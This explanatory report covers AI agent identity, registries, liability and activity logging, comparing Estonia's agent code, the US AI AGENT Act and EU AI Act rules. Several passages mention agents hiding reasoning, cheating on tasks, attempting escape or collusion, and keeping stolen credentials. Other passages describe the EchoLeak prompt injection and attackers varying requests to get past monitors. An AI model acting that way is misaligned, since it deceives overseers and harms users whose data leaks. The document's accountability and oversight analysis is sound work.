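Under the Singapore Consensus's principle of traceable identity, identifiers and credentials should let others verify an agent, attribute its actions afterwards and intervene if it malfunctions. If an agent keeps running after the session that authorised it ends, the organisation needs a clear policy on whether the agent's credentials expire, transfer or require new authorisation.

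The principle does not determine which option to use, and each has a drawback. If the credentials expire on Wednesday, the agent stops with many applications unread. If they transfer, a colleague becomes answerable for instructions that somebody else wrote. Fresh authorisation takes time but seems best for hiring, because the colleague can read the instructions before the agent rejects anyone else. It would also help to name the employer as the principal and the recruiter only as the person who gave permission, since the company will usually still exist after the recruiter leaves.

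The company accountable for an agent can disappear. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a rule requiring every AI to have a responsible owner or guardian fails when no human sponsor exists, or when a guardian vanishes and leaves an "orphan" AI. The paper treats this as a reason to give such systems a default legal status of their own. Hadfield and colleagues are more cautious about this, because people might escape liability by shifting it onto an agent. If a company hosts the agent, a simpler remedy would be for that company to shut it down once its principal no longer exists.

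### What the applicant gains

All three methods trace the hiring agent to the employer, whose name the applicant already knows from the rejection letter. The applicant still needs to learn about vendor C, which supplied the false match.

The methods are more useful to vendor C. If a subagent ordered checks on people who had never applied, vendor C could find out whose agent it was. The private table would probably be enough if vendors A and C had a contract, but a registry would be better if they had never dealt with each other.

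The delegation token may be the applicant's most direct route to vendor C. If it permits checks "with vendor C", anyone who obtains it learns that vendor C might have been involved. The registry's bill of materials would more likely lead the applicant to vendor A and lab B, which supplied the agent and its model. To be found in the registry, vendor C's agent would need its own registration, and the applicant would still need a reason to look for it.

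### Surveillance and pseudonyms

The cross-site tracking that worried Chan and colleagues could reveal a great deal about the people who use agents. Flanagan notes that someone might use an agent to manage a medical condition, find affordable housing or look for work without a current client noticing. The agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history because they may include the person's aims and constraints. With signed credentials, the OpenID provider can also track which services an agent uses, because it handles the logins.

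The usual reply is pseudonymity, in which pairwise identifiers make it harder for services to match their records and escrow keeps the person's name from them. This protects well against snooping by companies, but poorly against snooping by whoever can open the escrow. In the Chinese system, one state agency knows the person, another knows the agent, and neither can connect the two alone. He et al., whose institutions run the system, concede that the state can lawfully compel both agencies. They expect that the state would also appoint the keyholders if several parties had to open a cryptographic lock together, though such a lock would resist abuse better. The case for escrow therefore depends heavily on whether courts restrain the authorities. In hiring, employers have little privacy to lose because company details are largely public, but job seekers who apply through an agent have much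 more at stake.

### Why the named party may not be liable

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* recounts a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. Everyone knew the chatbot was Air Canada's, and the dispute was only over whether the airline was liable for it.

With agents, the answer is often less clear. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), an article in Just Security, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. So even if a register correctly names lab B as the developer of the underlying model, the applicant may have no claim against it. These gaps matter more if governments rely on the courts. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, while experts say that US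 law may not cover rogue agents.

One unsettled question is whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose the stricter rule on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Someone suing an AI maker would then have to show that it was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. From December 2026, an EU directive will make it easier to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

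Another question is how to divide the blame. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that agents create long, branching and partly opaque chains of causes, which the law on civil wrongs will struggle to untangle. Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. The applicant's case against the employer might be similarly simple if the employer rejected people without checking the matches. Dividing the cost between the employer and vendors A and C would be harder.

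Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But Srinivasan (2026) points out that the law does not specify how this works when several companies' systems interact. The employer and the vendors could all lose that defence and still blame one another. Srinivasan suggests that legislators settle this, perhaps by making each company liable for the whole loss, dividing the loss according to fault, or presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. Under the last rule, vendor A would be presumed primarily responsible for the false match, even if the agent's identifier named the employer.

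## Public registers and bills in Estonia, the United States and Asia

Hadfield and colleagues designed their registry to work without a new law, so joining it would be voluntary. Estonia's government and a US senator have proposed bills, not yet passed, that would create public registers. Estonia's would hold codes that each link an agent to a person, while the American one would list the companies that provide agents.

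### Estonia's agent code

People in Estonia already use an electronic identity to log in to public services and sign documents. Another system, Pääsuke, manages the right to represent someone else. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project page from the Estonian Information System Authority, which looks after this infrastructure, explains that agents need further rules because each service must be able to check that a piece of software is allowed to act for someone.

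On 17 June 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's broad initial proposal to give agents "AI ID codes", according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Agents would act for people, companies or other organisations, within limits that others could verify and audit. An agent might be allowed only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a fixed amount. The aim was that people would not have to give an AI assistant access to all their rights, services and data.

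By October the plan had become a narrower draft law. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which relays a report by the Estonian broadcaster ERR, describes an "agent code" that a person could register in addition to their own personal code. A shared register would link the agent code to the person, so that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. The ministry had first planned to let companies register too and to allow several agents per person, but the draft lets only individuals register, with one agent each. The government will see how that works before going further.

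The limit of one agent would hamper straw principals, because each borrowed identity would allow only one registered agent. But the narrower scheme fits the hiring case badly. The employer is a company, so it could not register. If the recruiter registered the hiring agent personally, the register would name somebody who might leave the job. A single code could at best lead an investigator to the recruiter, and it would not distinguish between the 40 subagents. The scheme would much better suit a job seeker who sends an agent to look for vacancies.

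Economy and Industry Minister Liina Vahtras defended state regulation by pointing out that people let agents read their email, check their bank balances and look for cheaper flights, and that an agent that buys the ticket may need the user's credit card details.

The government allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft. Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in an Estonian business newspaper, reported that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had already criticised it, while the other ministries had not commented. The State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved it by the deadline.

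The most detailed published criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. It sent 11 pages of comments, called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and warned that it could be dangerous if adopted as it stood. Arne Ansper, a Cybernetica development manager, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as the national ID card or its mobile equivalents. Ansper warned that overall security could fall if agents had weaker protection and users gave them broad authority.

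Without strong authentication, a stranger could type a job seeker's agent code into another program, and the job seeker would appear responsible for whatever that program did.

Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents identities, and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This is a smaller claim than the promise of "digital identities for AI agents" in the title of the June announcement. The reply might reassure anyone who feared that the state was about to treat software as a kind of person. But it doesn't answer Ansper's point, because a code that separates people from machines is also useless if an impostor can borrow it or an agent can log in as its user.

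The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026 as an amendment to the Public Information Act, as Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI*. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the stated aim by then was to show whether a person or an agent had performed an action, and to keep agents' actions safe, controllable and tied to a specific person. The same article reports that supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a publicity stunt. The bill still needs a vote in parliament.

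A register entry shows whose agent it is, but not what the agent did or was allowed to do. Estonia is working on those questions in Reason Reserve, a €1 million project that runs from May 2026 to April 2028. The Estonian Information System Authority distinguishes the project from the AI identity initiative, which deals with how a person or business grants authority to an agent. Reason Reserve deals with how a public institution verifies that authority and keeps the agent's actions traceable.

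The project separates three things an agent might do at a public service: look up information, take an action such as submitting an application, and obtain an approval or signature. Permission for one should not automatically include the next. For example, an agent allowed to read someone's tax records could not file a return on that basis, and an agent allowed to prepare the return might still have to wait for the person to sign it. Users should also be able to withdraw a permission, which would stop any further action under it.

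Reason Reserve will test all this, including the evidence that the agent leaves behind, on one complete service. If parliament passes the bill soon, people could be registering agent codes well before the project has settled how services should check an agent's authority or record its actions.

### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

The American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, starts instead from a concern about competition. Its sponsor is Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. His office's one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), presents the bill as a way to give individuals and businesses a real choice of agents and to stop a few large companies from dominating the market. Large online platforms would have to let outside agents act for their users, and the register is mainly meant to keep bad agents out.

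The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, would set detailed rules for "custodial user agents", software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on their behalf. The authorisation must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

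The provider registers, and a provider is any entity that operates or offers such an agent, including someone who runs one only for themselves. This partly fills a gap in schemes that depend on a hosting company, because an agent on a home computer would still have a named party behind it if the person running it obeyed the law.

A provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, before any of its agents uses a platform's interface for agents. The FTC may accept the provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or a certification body it recognises then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The wording seems to let a provider's agents start using the interface before anyone has checked the provider, since access requires registration but not a successful evaluation.

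Certification bodies would have to publish their standards and reassess providers periodically, which should make it harder to repeat TRUSTe's practice of certifying websites without checking them. No single provider or platform would be allowed to own a certifier or supply most of its revenue, but a certifier could still depend on fees from many providers, all of whom would prefer an easy test. This matters because the FTC would presume that a certified provider complies with its duties until somebody shows otherwise.

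#### How the draft links an agent to its user

The draft requires providers to register with the FTC, but not to register each agent or user. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office is less clear on this, because it refers to agents "registered with the FTC". If vendor A registered, the FTC would know that it offers a hiring agent, but not that instance `7f3c91` exists or that the employer started it.

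The agent's request would link it to the user. The FTC would have 180 days after enactment to write rules that make such requests verifiable and let users easily revoke an agent's access. By the same deadline, NIST, the standards agency, would have to identify or develop standards for "verifiable delegation". These would cover limited-scope credentials, ways to check an agent's identity and its provider's registration, prompt notice of revocation, and auditable records. The credentials would resemble the delegation token that a recruiter signs in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*.

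An investigator could therefore ask the platform which provider's agent made a request and confirm that provider's identity in the FTC's register, but would have to get the user's name and the records from the provider. This is close to the hosting company's private table, except that the company keeping the table would be registered and could lose its access to the platforms.

#### Records that the user can delete

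Under the June draft, a custodial user agent must keep "real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and show them to the user on request, except for any records the user has previously told the agent to delete.

This rule is sensible if its purpose is to protect users from their agents. A user whose agent bought the wrong flight could see what it did, and one who used an agent to manage an illness could erase the history. The rule works badly for anyone else the agent harms. An employer could have its hiring agent's records deleted before an applicant complained, and a fraudster would presumably always do so. The clause sets no minimum period for keeping records and gives only the user a right to see them.

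The clause also covers only actions. The record might show that a subagent marked an applicant as unsuitable, but the clause does not expressly require the agent to keep the instructions it received or the answer from vendor C. NIST's standards for auditable records could add some of this detail.

#### Passing authority to another agent

The draft restricts onward delegation. An agent may not transfer the authority it got from a user to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" unless the user has given express, specific and revocable authorisation and the recipient is subject to the same duties as the first agent. A user who agrees to a transfer should therefore remain protected further along the chain.

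The clause can be read in two ways. If "operated by another entity" applies to the whole list, the restriction covers only agents that other companies run, and vendor A's hiring agent could create its 40 subagents freely. If the phrase applies only to "artificial intelligence system", then "any other agent" includes the subagents, and the employer would have to authorise them specifically. Senator Warner's office summarises the rule as a bar on delegating any authority without the user's consent, which fits the stricter reading, but the summary omits both the ambiguous phrase and the second condition.

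The looser reading seems more practical. An agent may create subagents many times during a task, and a user who had to approve each one would soon stop reading the requests. The risk from a subagent is also easier to control when the same provider runs it and already owes the user the same duties. But under this reading, the draft would have no rule for recording a subagent or linking it to the agent that created it.

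It's also unclear what counts as transferring authority. When the subagent orders a background check, it may just be buying a report, as a recruiter would. It would look much more like delegation if vendor C's agent could decide which databases to search and contact the applicant's former employers in the employer's name. The employer would then have to authorise the transfer to vendor C specifically, so it would at least learn that vendor C was involved.

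#### Duties, penalties and people outside the bargain

The draft also requires an agent to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and forbids it from benefiting itself at the user's expense. The agent may not sell the user's data or use it for advertising or profiling. No contract or consent form can waive these duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects such rules to strain business models that depend on behavioural advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. It adds that sellers might try to influence agents instead of people.

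The draft places these duties on the agent, although software cannot pay a fine. A separate clause requires the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply, and attributes "a pattern or practice" of violations to the provider. Under another clause, the FTC must write rules for removing a provider from the register if one of its agents "has violated" the duties, which could mean a single violation. Senator Warner's office mentions removal for repeat violations, so that is probably the intention.

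Platforms could refuse access to an unregistered provider's agents, so removal from the register would be a serious penalty. The FTC could also treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. A platform could block an agent for repeated fraud without waiting for the FTC. If it refused access on privacy or security grounds, it would have to explain the refusal in a public report and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC.

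Nearly all of this protects users and platforms. The agent must avoid foreseeable harm to its user, who in the hiring case is the employer, but the draft gives it no such duty towards an applicant. The draft provides for a working group of federal agencies, which Senator Warner's office says the FTC would use to develop proposals on harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or honest mistakes. The summary doesn't mention harm to other individuals. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs many background checks on job applicants and which the bill would leave unchanged.

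The bill would cover only part of the hiring case. Vendor A would probably have to register if the hiring agent advertised the job on a very large professional network. This assumes that an employer counts as a "user", a word the draft does not define. Vendor C's service is unlikely to have 50 million customers, so it could still deal with unregistered agents.

#### From the June draft to the July bill

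Warner announced the bill's introduction on 21 July 2026 as part of a larger package of AI legislation. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), his office's press release, describes the same main elements as the draft: secure access to major platforms, duties to act in users' best interests, technical standards from NIST and an FTC register. It calls this a registry "for trusted AI agents", whereas Davis Wright Tremaine also describes providers as registering. The release does not mention record-keeping or onward delegation, so the wording discussed above comes from the June draft.

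Congress has not passed the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers approve it first, though a later Congress could take it up again. According to the draft's summary, the law would take effect one year after enactment, or earlier if the FTC finished its regulations before then. It would override state laws only where they were inconsistent with it, so California's AB 316 would probably remain in force.

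### Singapore and China

Singapore has issued voluntary guidance but has not set up a register. The Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, to tie that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and to record the authority that users delegate to agents. In the hiring case, each subagent's identity could point to the hiring agent, whose own identity could point to the recruitment department. These links would still hold if the recruiter left, and they cover subagents more directly than either bill does. But the employer would keep the records, and an applicant would have no public register to consult.

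China's state register, which He and colleagues describe, has two advantages over Estonia's code. It gives each agent a key that a service can check, and it accommodates people who use several agents. However, it is more vulnerable to straw principals, people named as responsible for agents that someone else controls.

The table compares the two bills with Singapore's framework.

| | Estonia's agent code | AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Singapore's framework |
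|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | An individual | The agent's provider | Nobody |
| What is registered | One agent code, linked to that person | The provider | Nothing; organisations identify their own agents |
| Records | The link between code and person; a separate project is studying evidence of actions | Real-time records of actions, which the user can see and delete | Authority that users delegate to agents |
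| Onward delegation | No rule announced | Needs the user's specific consent, and the recipient takes on the same duties; unclear for subagents | An agent's identity can point to a supervising agent |
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill with cabinet approval | Bill before Congress, introduced in July | Voluntary guidance |

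## What activity logs record and who keeps them

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would require an agent to record its actions. Researchers also want records of what led to those actions. Chan and colleagues suggest logging certain inputs and outputs, and perhaps changes to the agent itself, such as an update to its model. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) suggest logging every input and output of both the model and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles prompts, passes requests to tools and filters what comes back.

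Suppose vendor C's agent answered "possible match" and a faulty line of vendor A's code shortened this to "match" before the model read it. An investigator who had only the model's log would blame vendor C, because only a log of the code would show where the word "possible" was dropped.

### What each kind of entry can establish

A full log of the hiring round would include these kinds of entry:

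- User inputs, here the recruiter's request, show what the employer asked for and how much the wording left open.
- Tool calls and results show what the agent sent and what came back, including whether the subagent gave the applicant's correct date of birth.
- Messages to other agents include the instructions that the hiring agent wrote for its subagents. An investigator could see whether "a serious record" had turned into "any record" on the way.
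- Memory changes show what an agent saved for later. A mistaken note from this vacancy could affect applicants for the next one.
- Written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, can show how the agent interpreted an answer.
- Human approvals, which *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) counts among the evidence worth preserving, show whether a recruiter saw a rejection before it went out.

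Each entry also needs a time, a session identifier and the version of the model or code that produced it.

Ezell and colleagues match these entries to the causes they can reveal. A cause may lie in the system, such as poor training data, in the circumstances, such as a vague request or a broken tool, or in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking or misinterpreting a fact. The user's prompt is evidence only about the circumstances, while the model's reasoning and actions can help identify all three kinds of cause.

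*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives special weight to an agent's written reasoning because it often shows the agent's intent before the agent affects anything outside itself. But Ezell and colleagues warn that this reasoning may not match the process that produced the action. Penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can also teach it to hide that reasoning. An investigator should therefore compare the reasoning with what the agent did.

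Logs can preserve evidence that exists only briefly elsewhere. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends recording where all outside data came from, how much freedom the user gave the agent, and the full contents of any memory that the agent can rewrite. If an agent read an online résumé containing a hidden instruction, and the applicant deleted the instruction a day later, the log might hold the only copy.

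The EchoLeak case shows how much remains unknown without such records. Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

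### A sample entry

This invented entry covers the step at which the subagent marked the applicant as unsuitable:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 March 2026, 08:41 UTC |
| Agent | `vendorA-hiring-4.2:c05e18` |
| Created by | `vendorA-hiring-4.2:7f3c91` |
| Instruction | "Mark as unsuitable anyone with a serious criminal record" |
| Request | To vendor C's agent: name and date of birth from application 2,318 |
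| Answer | "Possible match: fraud conviction, 2019. Same name, different birth year" |
| Vendor C's reference | `C-88214` |
| Reasoning | "The check found a fraud conviction, which is a serious record" |
| Action | Marked application 2,318 as unsuitable |
| Human approval | None requested |
| Hash of previous entry | `e91b04…` |

The entry shows which agents made mistakes. Vendor C's agent offered a doubtful match, and the subagent treated it as certain. The entry also shows whose instruction the subagent was following, because the "created by" field identifies the hiring agent. The recruiter's original sentence should be in the hiring agent's own log.

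The investigator can see from the reference number that vendor C holds another record. The entry doesn't establish who is accountable. It also doesn't prove that the employer had stopped reviewing rejections, because a recruiter might have reviewed this one later. To check, the investigator would have to find the entry for the rejection email.

### The hosting company's log and the tool provider's log

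Vendor A's log contains the instruction and the reasoning behind the subagent's action, while vendor C's log contains only what vendor C received and what its agent did next, such as which databases it searched. Chan and colleagues expect hosting companies' logs to be more useful for studying how a tool affects an agent's behaviour, and tool providers' logs to be more useful for studying the effects of the tool itself. They think tool providers have strong reasons to keep logs anyway, to help prevent abuse and improve their services.

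Vendor A's and vendor C's logs should both contain the request for a background check. If the birth year is 1988 in vendor A's log and 1998 in vendor C's, either something changed it on the way or one of the logs is wrong. The two companies can find such a discrepancy only if they can match their entries.

Some facts may be in neither log. For example, an agent that works through a browser might rely on a data policy that its user accepted in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep extra details about tools when available, including how the agent gained access, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before and after use. Users may be the only ones who know which accounts and settings they gave an agent, so developers could ask them to share that information voluntarily.

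### Detail, thresholds and retention

A log can contain anything from occasional samples to a complete record. Chan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a complete record in a high-risk setting. As with agent cards, fuller records cost more and intrude more on privacy. Chan and colleagues also suggest that in some cases it may be enough to record that an agent used a tool, but not what it sent or received. Such a record would show that vendor C was involved but not that the match was doubtful.

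Ezell and colleagues instead propose storing complete records by default and limiting who receives them. That seems better for hiring, since nobody can tell in advance which of the 4,000 applications will lead to a dispute. But vendor A would then hold thousands of people's job histories.

A log can also leave out minor actions. Using price to decide which actions are minor would work badly, because a cheap background check can keep someone from being hired. A better rule would require a full entry whenever an agent rejects a person or sends personal data to another company.

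Logs may need to be kept long after the agent stops running. Chan and colleagues point out that harm can appear late, and that a user may start a second agent with the first one's instructions and memory. An investigator would then need both logs to trace what is effectively one agent.

Ezell and colleagues recommend a standard retention period that companies extend when an investigation begins. Companies could keep logs longer from the start if an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's accounts. Ezell and colleagues cite as a model Anthropic's 2025 practice of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Thirty days is too short for recruitment systems, for which the AI Act will require six months.

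### Protecting a log against changes

The company that runs a log can usually edit it. One defence is a hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before it. In the version in *aiAuthZ* (2026), every entry has a sequence number and a hash, or fingerprint. For entry 300, the calculation is:

`hash 300 = SHA-256(hash 299, 300, contents of entry 300)`

If somebody at vendor A edits entry 300, the stored hash no longer matches, and a program that recomputes the chain will report the break. A deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering. But someone who controls the whole log could hide an edit by recomputing that entry's hash and every later one. Vendor A should therefore regularly deposit the latest hash in a place where vendor A cannot change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes using a blockchain for this and storing the sensitive records elsewhere.

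A hash chain can't reveal an action that the log never included. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent software's own log caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. Vendor C's log is an outside record of background checks. No company besides vendor A sees a subagent mark an applicant as unsuitable, so vendor A would need a separate recorder for that step.

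Permanent records also conflict with people's right to have their data deleted. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents and includes only a fingerprint of them in the chain. When the retention period ends, it erases the contents but leaves the entry, so the chain can still be verified. An investigator could confirm years later that a subagent ordered a check and marked somebody as unsuitable, but the log would no longer contain the details.

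### Who may see a log

Few people need to see everything in a log, so Chan and colleagues propose limiting both the level of detail and the number of records each person can see. The information could be aggregated into statistics, de-identified by removing names, or left fully identifiable. A person could have access to all records, only the results of approved searches, or only specified records that they have given a compelling reason to see.

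For example, a regulator looking for bias across many employers could start with rejection rates. A researcher studying how agents misinterpret background checks might search de-identified entries. Someone investigating the applicant's complaint would need identifiable records, but only for that application. Chan and colleagues suggest that a third party could approve such requests.

Removing names offers limited protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. A list of someone's employers and dates could easily identify them even without a name.

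Organizations that keep logs can also record who reads them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes a tamper-proof log that records each time a reviewer opens a customer's conversation. Vendor A could use a similar log to deter staff from browsing applicants' files.

### Real-time monitoring and no-logging contracts

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that the hosting company can intervene. It doesn't require a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app's filter, which can delete a harmful message without anyone keeping the chat. Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as spending limits or a ban on certain tools. It could stop a subagent that ordered 5,000 background checks, but it would probably miss a single false match, which looks much like any other answer.

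By 2024, some cloud companies offered business customers contracts under which the companies monitored for abuse without logging prompts or outputs. Google's version of "no logging" still kept logs for 72 hours.

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both concluded that checking each request separately misses serious misuse. An attacker can send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request until one works. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an attack on about 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials between sessions. A monitor needs some stored history to detect such patterns.

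On 9 June 2026, Anthropic imposed 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even on customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with the approach OpenAI took in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem.

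Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September and opened it as a public beta in November. Customers store the data under their own encryption keys and receive the alerts. Pogorelec reports that the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. The two companies' approaches are now much alike, since both need some stored history but let customers hold it.

The current terms still have many exceptions:

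- OpenAI by default keeps logs that may include prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Customers need approval for zero retention, and OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models and customers to investigate or prevent severe risks.
- Anthropic's *API and data retention* requires 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models, unless the customer uses the new arrangement or has special permission.
- Zero retention generally doesn't cover agents that these companies host. OpenAI's agent service and Anthropic's Managed Agents store data until the customer deletes it, although customers who host Managed Agents themselves can keep the transcripts on their own systems.
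- Outside tools follow their own rules, so a zero-retention contract with lab B would not affect vendor C's log.

If vendor A had a no-logging contract with lab B, vendor A could still keep its own log. It would be a greater problem if the employer demanded a no-logging contract from vendor A. The employer might then hold the only full record of its own hiring decisions, and an applicant would depend on the employer to keep it and hand it over. The labs' automated checks would probably not help, because they look for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials, or for agents that break into other systems. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero retention may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies for it.

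### Model deployment cards

The public could learn from logs without seeing individual records. Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies regularly publish a "model deployment card", a report on how their models behave in real use. Existing model cards rely mainly on pre-release tests, which can miss rare behaviour and effects on the economy.

One part of the card would cover outside use, and might include how often users misuse a model or try to get around its safeguards, how honest and reliable the model is, and what people use it for. The other part would cover use inside the AI company, including agents' attempts to escape or collude, how often they cheat on tasks, and how many employees can access the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Companies could publish a card every quarter and share some details only with auditors or regulators.

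Hadfield and colleagues think the cards would be fairly easy to produce because developers already have most of the data. They hope that one company's example would put pressure on others, and that legislation might eventually require the cards. But without common definitions or outside checks, a company could make its figures look better by counting fewer events as cheating or escape attempts.

Lab B could also have gaps in its data if customers keep the logs. If it received only brief alerts about some customers, it could count the alerts but not measure how reliably its model worked for those customers. Lab B might still warn employers on its card that its model often treats uncertain information as fact. But employers would learn little about vendor A's hiring agent, whose instructions and tools come from vendor A, unless vendor A published its own card.

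## Logging and log retention under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of these logs compulsory, but only for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for purposes or in regulated products that the Act lists. The Act treats an agent like any other AI system, so whether anyone must log an agent's actions depends on what the agent is for.

### Why the hiring agent is high-risk

Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or how it is used. The product rule covers AI in goods such as medical devices, for which EU law already requires an outside safety assessment. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, in fields such as education, employment, credit and border control.

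*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents into nine categories and finds that most have the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. The rules for them still differ greatly depending on their use. An agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates is high-risk because it falls under the employment entry in Annex III. An assistant that books flights and hotels usually isn't high-risk, and under the Act its maker mainly has to meet the transparency rules in Article 50. An employer's version that also monitored the performance of travelling staff would be high-risk, because Annex III covers that kind of monitoring.

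Vendor A's hiring agent would still fall under the high-risk rules if a recruiter made the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, so the agent is high-risk before any employer uses it.

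Some systems in Annex III fields are exempt from high-risk classification, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act in July, describes the exempt systems as posing no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and still register the system. A tool that only finds free slots for interviews might qualify, but an agent that rejects applicants almost certainly would not.

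General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Suppose the employer gives its 4,000 applications to an ordinary AI office assistant instead of vendor A's product. Nannini and colleagues suggest that makers of such assistants either use contracts and technical measures to exclude uses like recruitment, or design for the strictest rules they can foresee. An employer that used an assistant for recruitment despite such an exclusion could take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

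### What Article 12 requires a system to record

As the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The lifetime is that of the system, which may be years, even if each subagent runs for only a few minutes. The system must be able to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

- Identifying situations in which the system may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, or may undergo a "substantial modification".
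- Helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on sale.
- Helping the deployer, here the employer, to monitor the system in use.

*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition of a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

The three purposes do not include resolving an individual's complaint. A log that could reveal a pattern of false matches would probably help the rejected applicant too, but vendor A could design its log to show patterns and record little about each person. The recital behind Article 12, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) cites when discussing hiring, likewise links records to traceability, compliance checks and monitoring.

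The Act sets a minimum list of log contents only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance by their faces. These systems must be able to record when each use started and ended, which reference database was searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Vendor C's agent similarly matches people by name and date of birth. Someone investigating the false match would want the same information, but the list doesn't apply to background checks.

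For other systems, the provider must decide what to record. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, derives what to log from the system's purpose and risk assessment. The provider defines the purpose and any planned changes, identifies situations that could lead to harm or to a substantial modification, and decides how to detect them. For each risk, it then checks whether existing logs would show the relevant events, weighs the cost of adding new ones, and chooses their format and level of detail.

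Under this method, vendor A would log vendor C's exact answer as well as the subagent's verdict if it had listed "the agent treats a doubtful match as certain" among its risks. If it had overlooked that risk, it might log only the verdict. The quality of the log therefore depends heavily on how well the provider anticipated failures, but investigators most need records of failures that nobody foresaw.

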